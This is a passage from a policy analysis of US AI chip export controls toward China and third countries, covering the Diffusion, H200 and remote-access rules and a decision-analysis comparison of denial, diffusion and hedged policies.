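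Neither kind of resistance has been decisive so far. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales even though billions of dollars were at stake, and in July it let them resume even though the chips could still have ended up in a Chinese supercomputer. The November 2026 rule on remote access tightened controls again. It did not originate in the Commerce Department, which also promotes AI exports; BIS says it was the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

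### The cost of changing course

Washington's freedom to change its chip policy costs customers and suppliers money. A company that builds a data center cannot get its money back if the chips never arrive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, found that investments of this kind are especially sensitive to risk, so a government that wants more of them needs stable and credible policies. Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and related purchase commitments, and another $0.4 billion for the H200.

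In China, another policy change would do little harm to America's reputation, because Chinese companies already have good reason not to rely on American chips. It could do more harm in other countries, where American companies have a better chance of keeping their customers. The November 2026 rule that abolished the worldwide licensing scheme also imposed new license requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted American-owned buyers. Nvidia says that export controls have already led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from its competitors. Nvidia benefits from making this claim, but Malaysia's interest in Huawei's chips makes it believable.

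## What happened when the United States tried hedged policies?

Malaysia and other customers have good reason to expect American chip policy to change again. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington issued three sets of rules that fell between full denial and full diffusion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, but BIS never enforced it. The H200 rule let China buy older chips on conditions, but Nvidia stopped shipping under it after ten months. The remote-access rule, which restricts who may use American chips in other countries, was 16 days old on December 5, 2026.

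### Limits by country: the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It created a *tiered regime*, which sorts countries into groups with different access to chips. The top group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy nearly as many chips as they wanted. BIS would continue to deny chips to the bottom group, which contained China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. The middle group contained all other countries, including India, Malaysia, the Gulf states, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

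Each country in the middle group could receive a total of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of compute, from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country whose government signed a security agreement with Washington could receive twice as many. Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, limited these orders to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, and barred buyers from going through distributors.

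Companies could avoid the country caps by becoming *verified end users*, a status for operators whose data centers met American security standards. A company from the top group could apply once and then build almost anywhere outside the bottom group. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in top-group countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle group could seek the same status for a single country, which would have let it buy up to about 320,000 H100s there over two years.

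Under the rule, an American cloud company with compute equal to 2 million H100s could have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times the cap for all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers combined. The rule would therefore have let a lot of compute into middle countries if a trusted operator ran it.

The aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted certain security measures, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The caps might also have reduced the leaks that weaken denial. ChinaTalk later estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100-equivalents, mostly in Southeast Asia. The basic caps would have limited Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia to about 200,000 H100s combined. Trusted companies and small orders would have added to that total,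 but BIS would have known much more about who held the chips.

The rule suited people who expected powerful AI within a few years and thought the location of big data centers mattered. Its caps covered the years through 2027, when Anthropic expected such AI to appear. Anthropic supported the rule but asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders, which smugglers could combine, and to allow more chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centers.

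Other American technology companies mostly attacked the rule. Oracle warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors, and Microsoft objected to how it treated countries such as India, Switzerland and the UAE. The European Commission also protested, because the rule put ten European Union members in the top group and 17 in the middle one. A company in Berlin could have bought chips freely, but a company in Warsaw could not, even though both are in the EU's single market.

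Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration had chosen to bargain with governments one at a time, and President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both middle countries.

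BIS promised to replace the rule but took 18 months to formally rescind it. Meanwhile, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

No exporter ever had to comply with the caps, so nobody knows how they would have affected Chinese AI or Huawei's exports. The rule's failure is evidence that Washington found it politically hard to rank friendly governments in public, and even harder to defend the ranking after the president who issued it left office.

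The caps would also have become outdated. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the share provided by 50,000 H100s falls to about a sixth of its original size in two years. The chips that Qatar may receive through 2028 could equal about 1 million H100s, or 20 times the basic cap. BIS could have raised the caps, but each increase would have reopened the argument about who deserved how many chips.

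### Older chips for China: the H200 rule

The H200 rule of January 2026 limited the quality of the chips. BIS moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as qualifying, and well below those for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

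The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it had done under earlier rules. For each application, the exporter has to certify that:

- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to users in the United States;
- no American order will wait because of the sale, and no factory capacity will move away from making similar or better chips for Americans;
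- the sale does not break the separate controls on military users;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave the United States, although it may test only a sample from each batch.

The exporter must also list the buyer's remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

The easier standard applies only to chips exported from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that go to China from anywhere else, so a processor made in Taiwan has to go through the United States first to qualify for the easier standard. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips took this route so that the United States could collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on imports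 avoids that problem.

A 25% payment on the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter would have been about $600 million. On a million H200s at $34,000 each, it would be $8.5 billion. The payment gives the government a financial reason to continue the sales but does not limit what China can do with the chips.

This policy suits someone who thinks AGI will probably not arrive while these chips are still important, and wants the revenue in the meantime. The performance limits are fixed, so the gap between what China may buy and what Americans use will widen every year. If AGI is far off, the policy will slowly turn back into denial unless BIS raises the limits. But the H200s sold to China in 2026 may still be running if AGI arrives by 2029.

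BIS readily approved licenses for China, covering more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If each chip was about as powerful as an H100 and smuggling and renting continued, delivering them all would have raised the compute China gained in 2026 from about 2 million H100-equivalents to nearly 3 million.

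The scale of the approvals raises doubts about how closely officials examined them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Staff may have been slow, and speed alone does not prove that they skipped checks. But case-by-case review is a safeguard only if reviewers have enough time to examine each sale and are able to reject it.

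Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. The records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", and Beijing later held up in Hong Kong most of the H200s that had left the United States. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan.

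Beijing's restrictions would be enough to explain the halt. American politics may also have contributed, since Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Technopolis News reports that Huang had earlier called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", but that he had resigned by the time of the halt and returned to the job only on November 23.

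China received too few of these chips to show whether selling them was wise. Beijing mostly declined the compromise Washington designed, so the result was close to denial. But the compromise still had drawbacks for the United States. Congress saw the administration approve hundreds of thousands of chips for a rival, and the chips in Hong Kong may yet enter China.

### Who may use the chips: the remote-access rule

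BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data center could therefore lawfully rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy them.

The November 2026 rule gets around the old advice by controlling what happens to the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know the center will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster says sellers cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for goods with little American content does not apply.

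The threshold mainly affects training new frontier models, which takes far more than 760 H100s. But a company can run a finished model for many customers on 760 chips. If a hundred separate data centers each stayed just under the limit, they could lawfully supply Chinese companies with about 76,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running their models overseas (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

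The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorized users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licenses if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft could therefore fill a data center in Johor without applying to BIS, as long as it did not rent too much of it to Chinese companies, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply.

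This exemption gives more of the region's compute to companies that the US government can easily regulate. It may also annoy governments that want their own data centers. Malaysia was already considering Huawei's chips partly because it wanted more control over national data.

A license requirement for Singapore catches fewer chips than Nvidia's sales figures might suggest. In 2025 the Singapore government said that buyers there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales but that only 1% of the chips physically arrived (Latiff and Kok, 2026, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*). Whether the exporter needs a license depends on where the chips are going, so a Singaporean company that sends its chips to Johor comes under the requirement for Malaysia.

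BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. This spares companies such as ByteDance some disruption, but the same chips can be switched to running language models. To enforce the exemption, BIS would have to find out what software a tenant is running, which is harder than finding out who the tenant is.

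The rule also requires chip factories such as TSMC's to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a license. This would make it harder for a front company in Singapore or Malaysia to order chips secretly meant for China. Dies made by TSMC have reached Huawei before, in violation of the controls.

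One large gap remains. As Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which requires no chip exports. Washington could seize or shut down such a data center more easily than one in Malaysia, but until it did, a Chinese lab could train models there.

The rule suits someone who wants to sell chips to third countries but deny China compute no matter when AGI arrives. India, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped, can buy chips for its own use without a license. The Gulf states need a license because BIS restored the older requirements that covered them. Elsewhere, how the rule applies depends less on a country's rank than on what its data centers do. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tougher license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

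### How markets and China responded

BIS released the rule on November 16, days after Huang resigned over reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it was probably not the only reason for the rule, which Wiley calls "long-awaited".

In response, shares in Malaysia's YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell nearly 10% the next day, and several Japanese and Taiwanese data center suppliers lost more than 5%, Latiff and Kok report. Malaysia had approved about $95 billion of investment related to data centers since 2021, and Thailand had 42 data centers representing about $23 billion. Analysts at a Malaysian bank expected the longest delays at sites that depended on Chinese AI customers or rented out chips without making clear who used them.

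Nvidia then went further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would continue once the companies had worked out how to comply. A seller that does not know who rents its customers' chips may find it safer to ship nothing than to apply for a license.

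SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Much of that business may resume under a license, with other customers or in another country. It is too early to tell whether Chinese labs have lost much compute, because data centers that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

China had so far responded only with statements. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry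 named a measure it would take.

The complaint about the leaders' agreement could still matter. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the rule came out just as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping in China. The administration may have issued the export controls to gain leverage in negotiations, and if so, it might later trade some of them away.

### The bills before Congress

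Two bills would put parts of the policy into law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of American technology. BIS now has to control it indirectly, by regulating how chips are moved and used, and a data center owner could argue in court that renting out chips it already holds is not an export, just as it was not in 2009. The bill would weaken that argument and could also let BIS regulate Chinese companies' use of data centers in the United States.

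The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt them. These controls are aimed at China's own chip factories, which better enforcement against rented chips does nothing to slow. Nanos and colleagues expected more legislation on both rented chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2026. If Congress passes the bills, a later administration will find it harder to abandon these controls, and also harder to adjust them if it learns that AGI is far off.

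### What each rule limits

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | H200 rule (January 2026) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Three groups covering the whole world | China and Macau | Licenses for five more countries, and limits on Chinese companies everywhere |
| Chip quality | Same limits for all advanced chips | H200, MI325X and weaker chips only | Same limits for all advanced chips |
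| Quantity | About 50,000 H100s per middle country through 2027, more for trusted companies | Half of American sales of the same chip | No national cap |
| Access | Security standards for trusted data centers | Buyers must screen remote users | License to supply Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth |
| Position in December 2026 | BIS never enforced it and has rescinded it | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | In force since November 19 |

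Officials need very different amounts of information to enforce these limits. A laboratory can measure a chip's quality in an afternoon, and customs officers can record where it goes. Counting every chip in a country is harder, because some arrive without paperwork. To limit access, officials must know which company is renting the chips, who owns it and sometimes what it is computing, and they must keep checking for as long as the chips run. Washington has moved toward limits on access, which best fit its concern about China but take the most work to enforce.

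### Can a hedge last?

The two rules failed or stalled for different reasons. The Diffusion Rule ended because a new president took office and the countries and companies it restricted protested. The H200 rule remained law, but Beijing kept out most of the chips and Nvidia stopped sending them. Two cases with such different causes are too few to conclude that every hedged policy will fail.

Denial has still been more stable. Since October 2022 two presidents of different parties have refused to let Nvidia sell its best chips to China, although both changed the rules for weaker ones. A refusal is simple to state and needs nobody else's cooperation. A hedge contains numbers that people can dispute, such as a cap of 50,000 chips or a limit of 12 million TPP, and the numbers go out of date as chips improve. It also depends on China accepting the chips Washington offers and on data center operators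 in Malaysia telling the truth about their tenants.

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made advanced chips, Morrison Foerster notes. Eighteen months later, the November rule brought back part of the policy that had been dropped. All five countries it singles out had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and its exemption for American companies resembles the old trusted status, with reports to BIS in place of an application. In the meantime, companies in Southeast Asia had built and financed data centers for Chinese tenants, and some of those companies are now trying to sell the chips.

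The remote-access rule has better prospects than the Diffusion Rule had. American cloud companies have less reason to fight it, because it favors them over local competitors, and Congress seems to want more controls of this kind. But BIS must enforce a rule it did not write. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. BIS's leaders had spent much of the year approving H200 sales and may not be eager to enforce other departments' work.

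They could weaken the rule without repealing it. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve nearly all of those for data centers, much as it approved 879,000 chips for China. It is also taking public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. The license decisions that follow in February will be better evidence of the policy than the rule's text.

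## Can a hedged policy beat both denial and diffusion?

Even a hedge that survives a change of president is worth having only if it does better than the simpler policies of denial and diffusion. The clearest case would be a hedge that *dominates* both, meaning that it is at least as good as each in every possible future and better than each in at least one. Officials could choose such a hedge without forecasting when AGI will arrive.

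But no hedge can dominate a policy that is the single best in some future, because in that future the hedge does worse. If denial is the best possible policy when AGI arrives in 2029, and diffusion is the best when it arrives in 2045, a compromise will look like a mistake in either year. It can still be the right choice today, when nobody knows which future is coming. The case for it depends on the range of probabilities over which it is the best choice.

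### Adding a hedge to the example

The next table adds two hedges to the earlier example, and its scores are also invented. Denial here means refusing chips to China and to any third country that might pass them on to China.

| | AGI soon | AGI late | Expected score if the chance of AGI soon is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Diffusion, including to China | 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 10 |
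| Good hedge | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Bad hedge | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability that AGI comes soon, the good hedge has an expected score of 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + *p*. It beats diffusion when *p* is above 22% and denial when *p* is below 57%, so it beats both across most of the defensible 10% to 60% range for AGI by the end of 2030. The good hedge also limits the damage from a bad forecast. Anywhere in that range, it scores at most 1.1 points less than the best policy, while denial can fall short by 4.4 points and diffusion by 3.6.

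The bad hedge is not the best policy at any probability, because a coin toss between denial and diffusion would do better on average. The coin toss would score an average of 5 at either date, and the bad hedge scores less than that at both.

The coin toss gives a test for any hedge. Denial and diffusion tie at 5 points when *p* is 37.5%, and a compromise has its best chance there because neither pure policy does well. A hedge helps only if it scores more than 5 at that point, which means its late score must exceed 8 minus 0.6 times its soon score. The good hedge has a soon score of 7, so it needs a late score above 3.8, and it gets 6. The bad hedge has a soon score of 4, so it needs a late score above 5.6, but it gets only 3.

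Leaks lower a hedge's score as well. The earlier example with leaks gave denial 5 and 2, and diffusion 2 and 8. If leaks also cut the good hedge's soon score from 7 to 4, it would be the best policy only when the chance of AGI soon was between 50% and 80%, and at 30% diffusion would win. But a hedge might be easier to enforce than full denial. If Washington watched a few hundred large data centers closely instead of watching every shipment badly, and the hedge kept its scores of 7 and 6, the hedge would beat leaky denial whether AGI came soon or late.

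### What makes a hedge good or bad?

Suppose each chip withheld from China increased security by the same amount and reduced market share by the same amount. Selling China half the chips it wanted would then score 5 and 5, the same as the coin toss, so there would be no point in compromising.

Halving the number of chips probably does worse than that. On the lower estimate for 2026, China gains 2 million H100-equivalents under denial and 4 million under open sales, so denial delays China's compute by about nine months. If Washington allowed half of the extra 2 million, China would gain 3 million and the delay would be less than four months. The first extra million shortens the delay more than the second because it is a 50% increase, while the second is only 33%. If security depends on the delay, this hedge scores about 4 if AGI is soon and 5 if it is late, but the test requires about 5.5.

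A good hedge therefore has to block the most dangerous sales first, so that the first restrictions provide most of the security. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to do this in third countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it allowed most shipments to the middle group of countries but restricted those needed for very large clusters. If most customers want small clusters and most of the danger comes from large ones, such a rule improves security a lot with little lost business.

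A hedge can also fail if security depends on keeping China below a threshold number of chips. If one Chinese lab could match the best American one with 100,000 chips, a policy that let 200,000 into China would give up nearly all the security that denial offers and still block some sales.

Some hedges also offend the countries they are meant to win over. An industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that a cap on each country's chips would work as a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each government. A country that ranks low may turn to Huawei even if its cap allows more chips than it needs.

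### Four designs

The table applies the test to four hedges that people have proposed or tried. Each hedge has two pairs of invented scores, one pair for if its supporters are right and one for if its critics are. The last column gives the range of *p* over which the hedge beats both denial and diffusion if its supporters are right.

| Design | Supporters' scores (soon, late) | Critics' scores (soon, late) | Best when *p* is |
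|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips to China, deny it chipmaking equipment | 0 and 9: passes | 0 and 7: fails | Below 41% |
| Rent compute to China, sell it no chips | 6 and 5: passes | 2 and 5: fails | 33–43% |
| Sell China older chips | 8 and 4: passes | 3 and 5: fails | 33–50% |
| Deny China, sell freely to third countries | 9 and 5: passes | 5 and 5: fails | 25–75% |

### Sell the chips, withhold the machines

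Controls on chipmaking equipment have wide support. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, reports very little debate about them and says the whole dispute is about chips. ITIF (2025) opposes broad bans on chips but credits the Biden administration with persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced machines. The October 2022 controls were a hedge of this kind. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, they restricted equipment but let China keep buying chips below certain performance limits, partly so that Chinese firms would not develop their own.

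Ben Thompson went much further in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025). He proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei have its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, while closing the gaps in the equipment controls. His main aim was to prevent a war. China has a reason not to attack Taiwan if it needs TSMC, and he argued that chip bans weaken that reason while American AI still depends completely on the island. Beijing might also attack sooner if the United States looked close to building militarily decisive AI that China could not match.

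By this argument, denial has a drawback that the scores for early AGI don't include. Its size depends on how much chips influence Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, which nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows. Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI" and calls some parts of it dangerous on their own.

The plan does almost nothing for an official worried about AGI in 2029, because new equipment controls would not weaken Chinese AI until about 2030. It therefore scores the same as diffusion if AGI comes soon, and it passes the test only if the controls raise its score for late AGI above 8. If they do, the plan dominates plain diffusion.

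Export controls encourage China to build its own chipmaking tools. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that they also lead China to buy more from suppliers in other countries, which eventually hurts American toolmakers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that replacing foreign equipment was official Chinese policy before the United States began its current controls in April 2018. Both could be true, since China could pursue an existing policy harder after losing suppliers.

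The controls have also been too loose to show what strict ones would do. Tech Policy Press reports that most Chinese factories can still legally buy the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* rejects the half of Thompson's bargain that allows chip sales. It argues that China already has the motive to close the gap in computing power, and it opposes selling China either chips or the machines to make them. Washington can withhold equipment under any chip policy, so the case for equipment controls does not depend on selling chips.

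### Rent the compute, keep the chips

CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes letting Chinese companies use American chips through the cloud. American firms could cut off access, and they would earn money twice, when Nvidia sold the chip and when the cloud company rented it out. CNAS adds that each contract renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas companies replace the chips they own only every three to four years.

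Chinese companies' actual contracts weaken this last point. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so renewals would come less often than chip replacements. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. INF Tech's chips are far too few to train a new frontier model, but both deals exceed the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold of about 760 H100s.

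Washington could still approve such licenses for operators it trusts. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, supported controlled renting in a letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under his proposal, Chinese customers could rent only chips no better than those they were allowed to buy, and cloud companies would log each job and block attempts to train frontier models.

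Renting might also help American intelligence, because US law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries for this reason.

Sorting permitted customers from forbidden ones is also hard. Tan notes that a buyer can hide behind a shell company or split a training run among several data centers, and that providers would have to pay for most of the checking. A provider outside the United States might decide that Chinese chips are less trouble.

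If AGI comes soon, the score for renting depends on whether officials would use the off switch. In the table, renting scores 6 if they cut China off in time and 2 if they do not. Because renting scores 5 if AGI comes late, it passes the test only if its expected score when AGI comes soon is above 5, which requires a more than 75% chance of a timely cutoff.

Officials may hesitate to cut off cloud access. Tan describes opponents of cloud controls who say Washington can use them "only once" and should save them for a serious threat. China could also retaliate. After the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and it controls 93% of the world's production of the magnets made from them. An official who expected similar restrictions might wait for better evidence that AGI was close, and miss the months in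 which a cutoff would have mattered.

### Sell chips that are some generations old

ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) proposes a simple hedged policy. Washington would ban all chip sales to organizations on its lists of security threats. Other Chinese companies could order any new chip after a fixed wait of six or 12 months. Nvidia could plan around a known date and would have no reason to design special chips for China. Under a 12-month wait, Chinese companies could probably order B200s today.

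ITIF calls this a return to a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and free trade in the rest. It faults the Biden administration for repeatedly expanding the controls and the Trump administration for never deciding how broad they should be. But a fixed wait would also be a poor way to set their scope, because which chips were restricted would depend only on how fast American chips improve.

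AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) explains that Nvidia is improving faster than Huawei, so a chip that stays 18 months behind the American frontier moves further ahead of anything China can make. Buyers can also make up for older chips by buying more of them, and many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s. AI Frontiers calculates that the January 2026 rule, which caps sales to China at half of American sales, could allow as many as 2 million H200s. That would more than double the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is physically in China. A time lag with a loose cap therefore gets the lower pair of scores in the table.

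Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* proposes sorting chips by use instead of age. Washington could deny China the best chips for training frontier models but sell it weaker ones suited to running them. Washington would thereby show Beijing that it opposes Chinese frontier AI but not Chinese economic growth. The distinction between training and running models makes sense if AGI is far off, but not if AI is about to automate AI research, because the chips that run models would then be doing the work of researchers.

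AI Frontiers and the House committee would both set export limits relative to China's chips and total compute. American firms could sell China chips that roughly match or slightly exceed the best it mass-produces, but only while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. AI Frontiers suggests a US-to-China ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below its estimate of the current ratio. The committee would limit China to a tenth of American compute.

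If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a ratio of 10 to 1 puts China about two and a half years behind. Lowering the ratio to 8 to 1 shortens that gap by only three months, while lowering it to 2 to 1 would leave a gap of only nine months. A strict ratio therefore keeps most of the benefit of denial if AGI comes soon, so it scores 8 in the table.

A 10-to-1 limit may also allow more sales than it seems to. If American compute rose from 18 million to 45 million H100-equivalents in a year, China's allowance would rise from 1.8 million to 4.5 million. Chinese factories make about 1 million a year, which would leave room for well over a million American chips.

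The greatest difficulty is measuring the ratio. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from nearly 8 to 1 to more than 20 to 1. The committee's rule would forbid every sale at 8 to 1 but let China double its stock at 20 to 1. The committee wants an annual intelligence assessment, but AI Frontiers points out that a wrong figure would lead officials to wrongly approve or block a year's orders, and that China would still have the chips after the figure was corrected. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips that China imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

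Other conditions on a sale are no easier to check. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the US government can hardly audit what happens to H200s once they are in China.

Beijing might not want chips chosen to match Huawei's. They would compete directly with the products it is trying to promote, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when Huawei had less to offer than it does now. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing will use any chips it lets in to keep up in AI while it builds its own industry. The late score of 4 in the table allows for this, and it would be lower still if Beijing refused the chips.

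### Deny China, sell to everyone else

The other three designs offer China something and limit the damage. Selling freely to third countries while refusing China avoids that trade-off, and it wins over the widest range in the table, from 25% to 75%. It scores lower than denial if AGI comes soon, because some chips will leak to China, and lower than diffusion if AGI comes late, because American firms give up their Chinese customers.

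If Beijing keeps American chips out, though, those customers are not available. Diffusion might then score only 5 if AGI is late, the same as selling only to third countries. Selling only to third countries would then dominate diffusion, because it would do as well if AGI were late and much better if AGI were soon.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* doubts that Washington can separate the two groups of buyers. It points to smuggling, and it reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models in one year on American hardware. Even chips that stay in other countries might give Chinese developers more resources. If leaks lowered the soon score to 5, this design would be no better than the coin toss.

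Washington can reduce the leaks, but the checks drive away some customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule binds even companies that had no part in the original export. Tan warns that such rules extend American authority over buildings in other countries and may push their owners toward Chinese chips. This matters most in Southeast Asia, where the market for rented data center space should grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years.

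Losing a customer in Malaysia does less harm than a large leak if AGI is near, and perhaps more if it is not. The merits of the design therefore still depend partly on when AGI arrives. But officials can adjust the checks by country, making them strict where many chips have gone missing and light elsewhere.

### Changing the policy on a signal

A hedge can also change over time. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to keep a plan ready for each of their eight futures, and intelligence agencies to watch for signs of which one is emerging. They suggest tracking how fast frontier AI is progressing, how quickly rivals replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment.

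BIS could save time by drafting two rules in advance, one that stops chip sales and one that relaxes them, and keeping both until it needs one. It can change a rule in a day, but replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months.

Interpreting the signals is harder, because two officials could read the same ones and recommend opposite policies. At the end of 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which points toward tighter controls. But Sullivan estimated in October that China was only about six months behind, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy, and Sullivan and Feldman expect export controls to do less good in that case.

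Sarma and colleagues are more specific in their review for RAND. They recommend that officials reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also list five things to monitor: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, whether larger investments in compute still produce better models, and abilities that matter for national security.

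They would not let any of these signals trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but none of them changed policy dramatically on its own. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A signal should therefore start a review whose outcome is not decided in advance.

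Washington has since acted very quickly on a capability, putting export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of their hacking abilities. It loosened the controls within three weeks. This supports the warning about automatic responses, because a fixed rule might have kept them in place. A chip sale is harder to correct than a license requirement for a model.

Lobbyists would have a harder time talking officials out of an automatic trigger. The House committee's limit on China's compute is close to an automatic trigger, and officials could apply it without agreeing on whether AGI is near. But if Chinese companies knew from a published trigger that sales would stop when AI passed a certain test, they would order as many chips as they could while the scores were rising.

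The most useful signal may be the hardest for the government to see. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the best early sign of a sudden acceleration. AI companies are in the best position to measure it, but each has reasons to keep its figures private, including fear of competitors and regulators. The government might need an agreement with all of them to get comparable figures.

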